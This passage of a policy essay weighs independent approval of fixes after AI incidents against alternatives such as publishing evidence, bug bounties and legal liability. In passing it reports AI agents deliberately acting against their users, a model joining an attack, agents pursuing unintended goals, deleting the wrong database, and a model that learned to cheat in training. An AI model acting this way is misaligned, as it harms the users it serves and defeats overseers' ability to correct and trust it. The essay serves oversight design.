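Delaying approval of a fix can cause harm. A customer who cannot use the repaired agent may write a hurried script that deletes even more data. O'Brien and colleagues also warn that a company that withdraws a model as a precaution may lose ground to less careful competitors. Nobody has measured how often delayed approval of an AI fix does more harm than early approval, so we can't assume that waiting is always safer. Deadlines and provisional closure limit the delay. The company can also exempt customers who would be in danger without the restricted function. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, a company restricts its model for everyone except customers it approved in advance, such as emergency services.

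#### Few outsiders are competent

The strongest objection to using outsiders widely is that there may not be enough of them. In May 2026 METR's Frontier Risk Report documented 44 incidents in which AI agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder. If three people spent eight weeks on each, the work would take about 24 person-years, and METR has only about 35 employees. The grading reduces this load by reserving outsiders for the worst cases. Many level 3 tests also don't need an expert in frontier models. For example, an ordinary software tester can check whether an agent deletes the wrong database. Judging why a model joined an attack is much harder, and for some years there may be too few people who can do it well.

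#### Sharing secrets creates security risks

METR's own record supports this objection. An attacker stole its key to public models and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks, according to METR (2026). Separately, a bug in a public service could have exposed unpublished evaluation data, which mistakenly included some sensitive model output. METR found no sign that attackers had obtained it.

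Reviewers can reduce the risk by working on the company's premises and seeing only the material their question requires. They can also describe what they had to leave out. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Xiyue proposes that anyone who keeps information secret should identify a specific risk and have that decision reviewed later. This would make it harder to use security as an excuse for hiding an embarrassing result.

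#### Owners may feel less responsible

A product team that expects someone else to catch its mistakes may test less carefully. The research on nurses suggests why, since each nurse may rely on the other, but nobody seems to have measured the effect in AI companies. The team should therefore test its own fix first and sign a prediction of how often the fix will fail in the reviewer's tests, which managers can compare with the results. The team should also remain responsible if the fix fails after approval, so that it cannot use the outside reviewer's signature as an excuse.

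#### Strict rules may discourage reporting

An engineer who expects a month of review may decide that a strange result was not an incident. Companies may also avoid calling in outsiders. METR's investigators worried about this at OpenAI, but nobody knows how many incidents would go unreported because of strict rules.

US pilots who report their own unintentional violations within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA can generally avoid a fine or suspension. An AI company could similarly protect staff who report promptly and punish those who conceal incidents. It should also keep level 1 quick, because most reports will end there. These measures will not help much with the worst incidents, where a company may have more to lose from the review than from any penalty for hiding the problem. Those cases need protected whistleblowers and inspections that the company cannot refuse.

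### Alternatives to an independent approver

A company could instead publish its evidence, pay people to break its fixes, or accept legal liability for closing incidents wrongly. These methods can expose a bad fix or punish the company for it, but none keeps a dangerous activity paused while people look for faults. They could replace some outside review at level 3, but at level 4 they can only supplement an approver.

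#### Publishing enough for anyone to re-test

Cotra argues that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgement, which is a good reason to publish evidence even when someone is responsible for approving the resolution. Anthropic has released the full transcript of the Claude Mythos 5 incident so that others can build on its analysis. Readers can check whether Anthropic described the model's reasoning fairly, but they would also need the repaired model and the environment to test a repair.

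Publication works best for a fault that anyone can trigger in a public product, as with Grok, which reporters tested without special access. It works less well for hacking ability or training methods. In its October update, Anthropic explains that it gives evaluators deep access instead of publishing everything because some information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Publication also doesn't require anyone to check, so a dull fault in a minor product may attract no testers.

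#### Rewards for breaking the fix

A bounty gives outsiders a reason to look for bugs. METR took a faulty public service offline during an attack, then restored it a few days later without noticing the bug. An independent security researcher found it, and METR paid them a bounty.

Bounties take work to run because someone has to judge every submission. Palisade Research's *Misalignment Bounty*, which collected reproducible examples of AI agents pursuing unintended goals, received 295 submissions and rewarded nine. A company that judges its own bounty can also reject an entry that would embarrass it.

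If nobody claims the reward, the fix may be good, or too few people may have tried. Suppose 20 people make a serious attempt and each has a 10% chance of finding a remaining fault. If their attempts are independent, the chance that all of them miss it is still about 12%. People who search with the same AI tools will probably miss more of the same faults. The company should therefore publish how many people tried and what access they had.

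#### Liability for false closure

A law could make a company pay more if it declares a fault fixed and the same fault then hurts someone. Like other liability, this would work best for harm that victims can easily trace. It would do little about a model that learned to cheat in training, because victims might never connect the harm to the company's claim that the fault was fixed.

Automatic penalties for every false closure would also encourage companies to resume work quietly without ever declaring an incident closed. The law should therefore treat resuming the work as closure. Extra damages could apply when the company skipped a required review, trained on the held-out test or removed an objection from the record. A company that followed the rule but still closed an incident wrongly would compensate the victims without paying extra damages.

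Liability could also bring in independent reviewers without a regulator. An insurer that had to cover the cost of wrongly closed incidents might insist on choosing the verifier. The insurer would have a financial stake too, but a much better one than the product team's, because it would lose money if the verifier approved a bad fix. It might still be too strict, since it would gain little when customers got a useful feature back.
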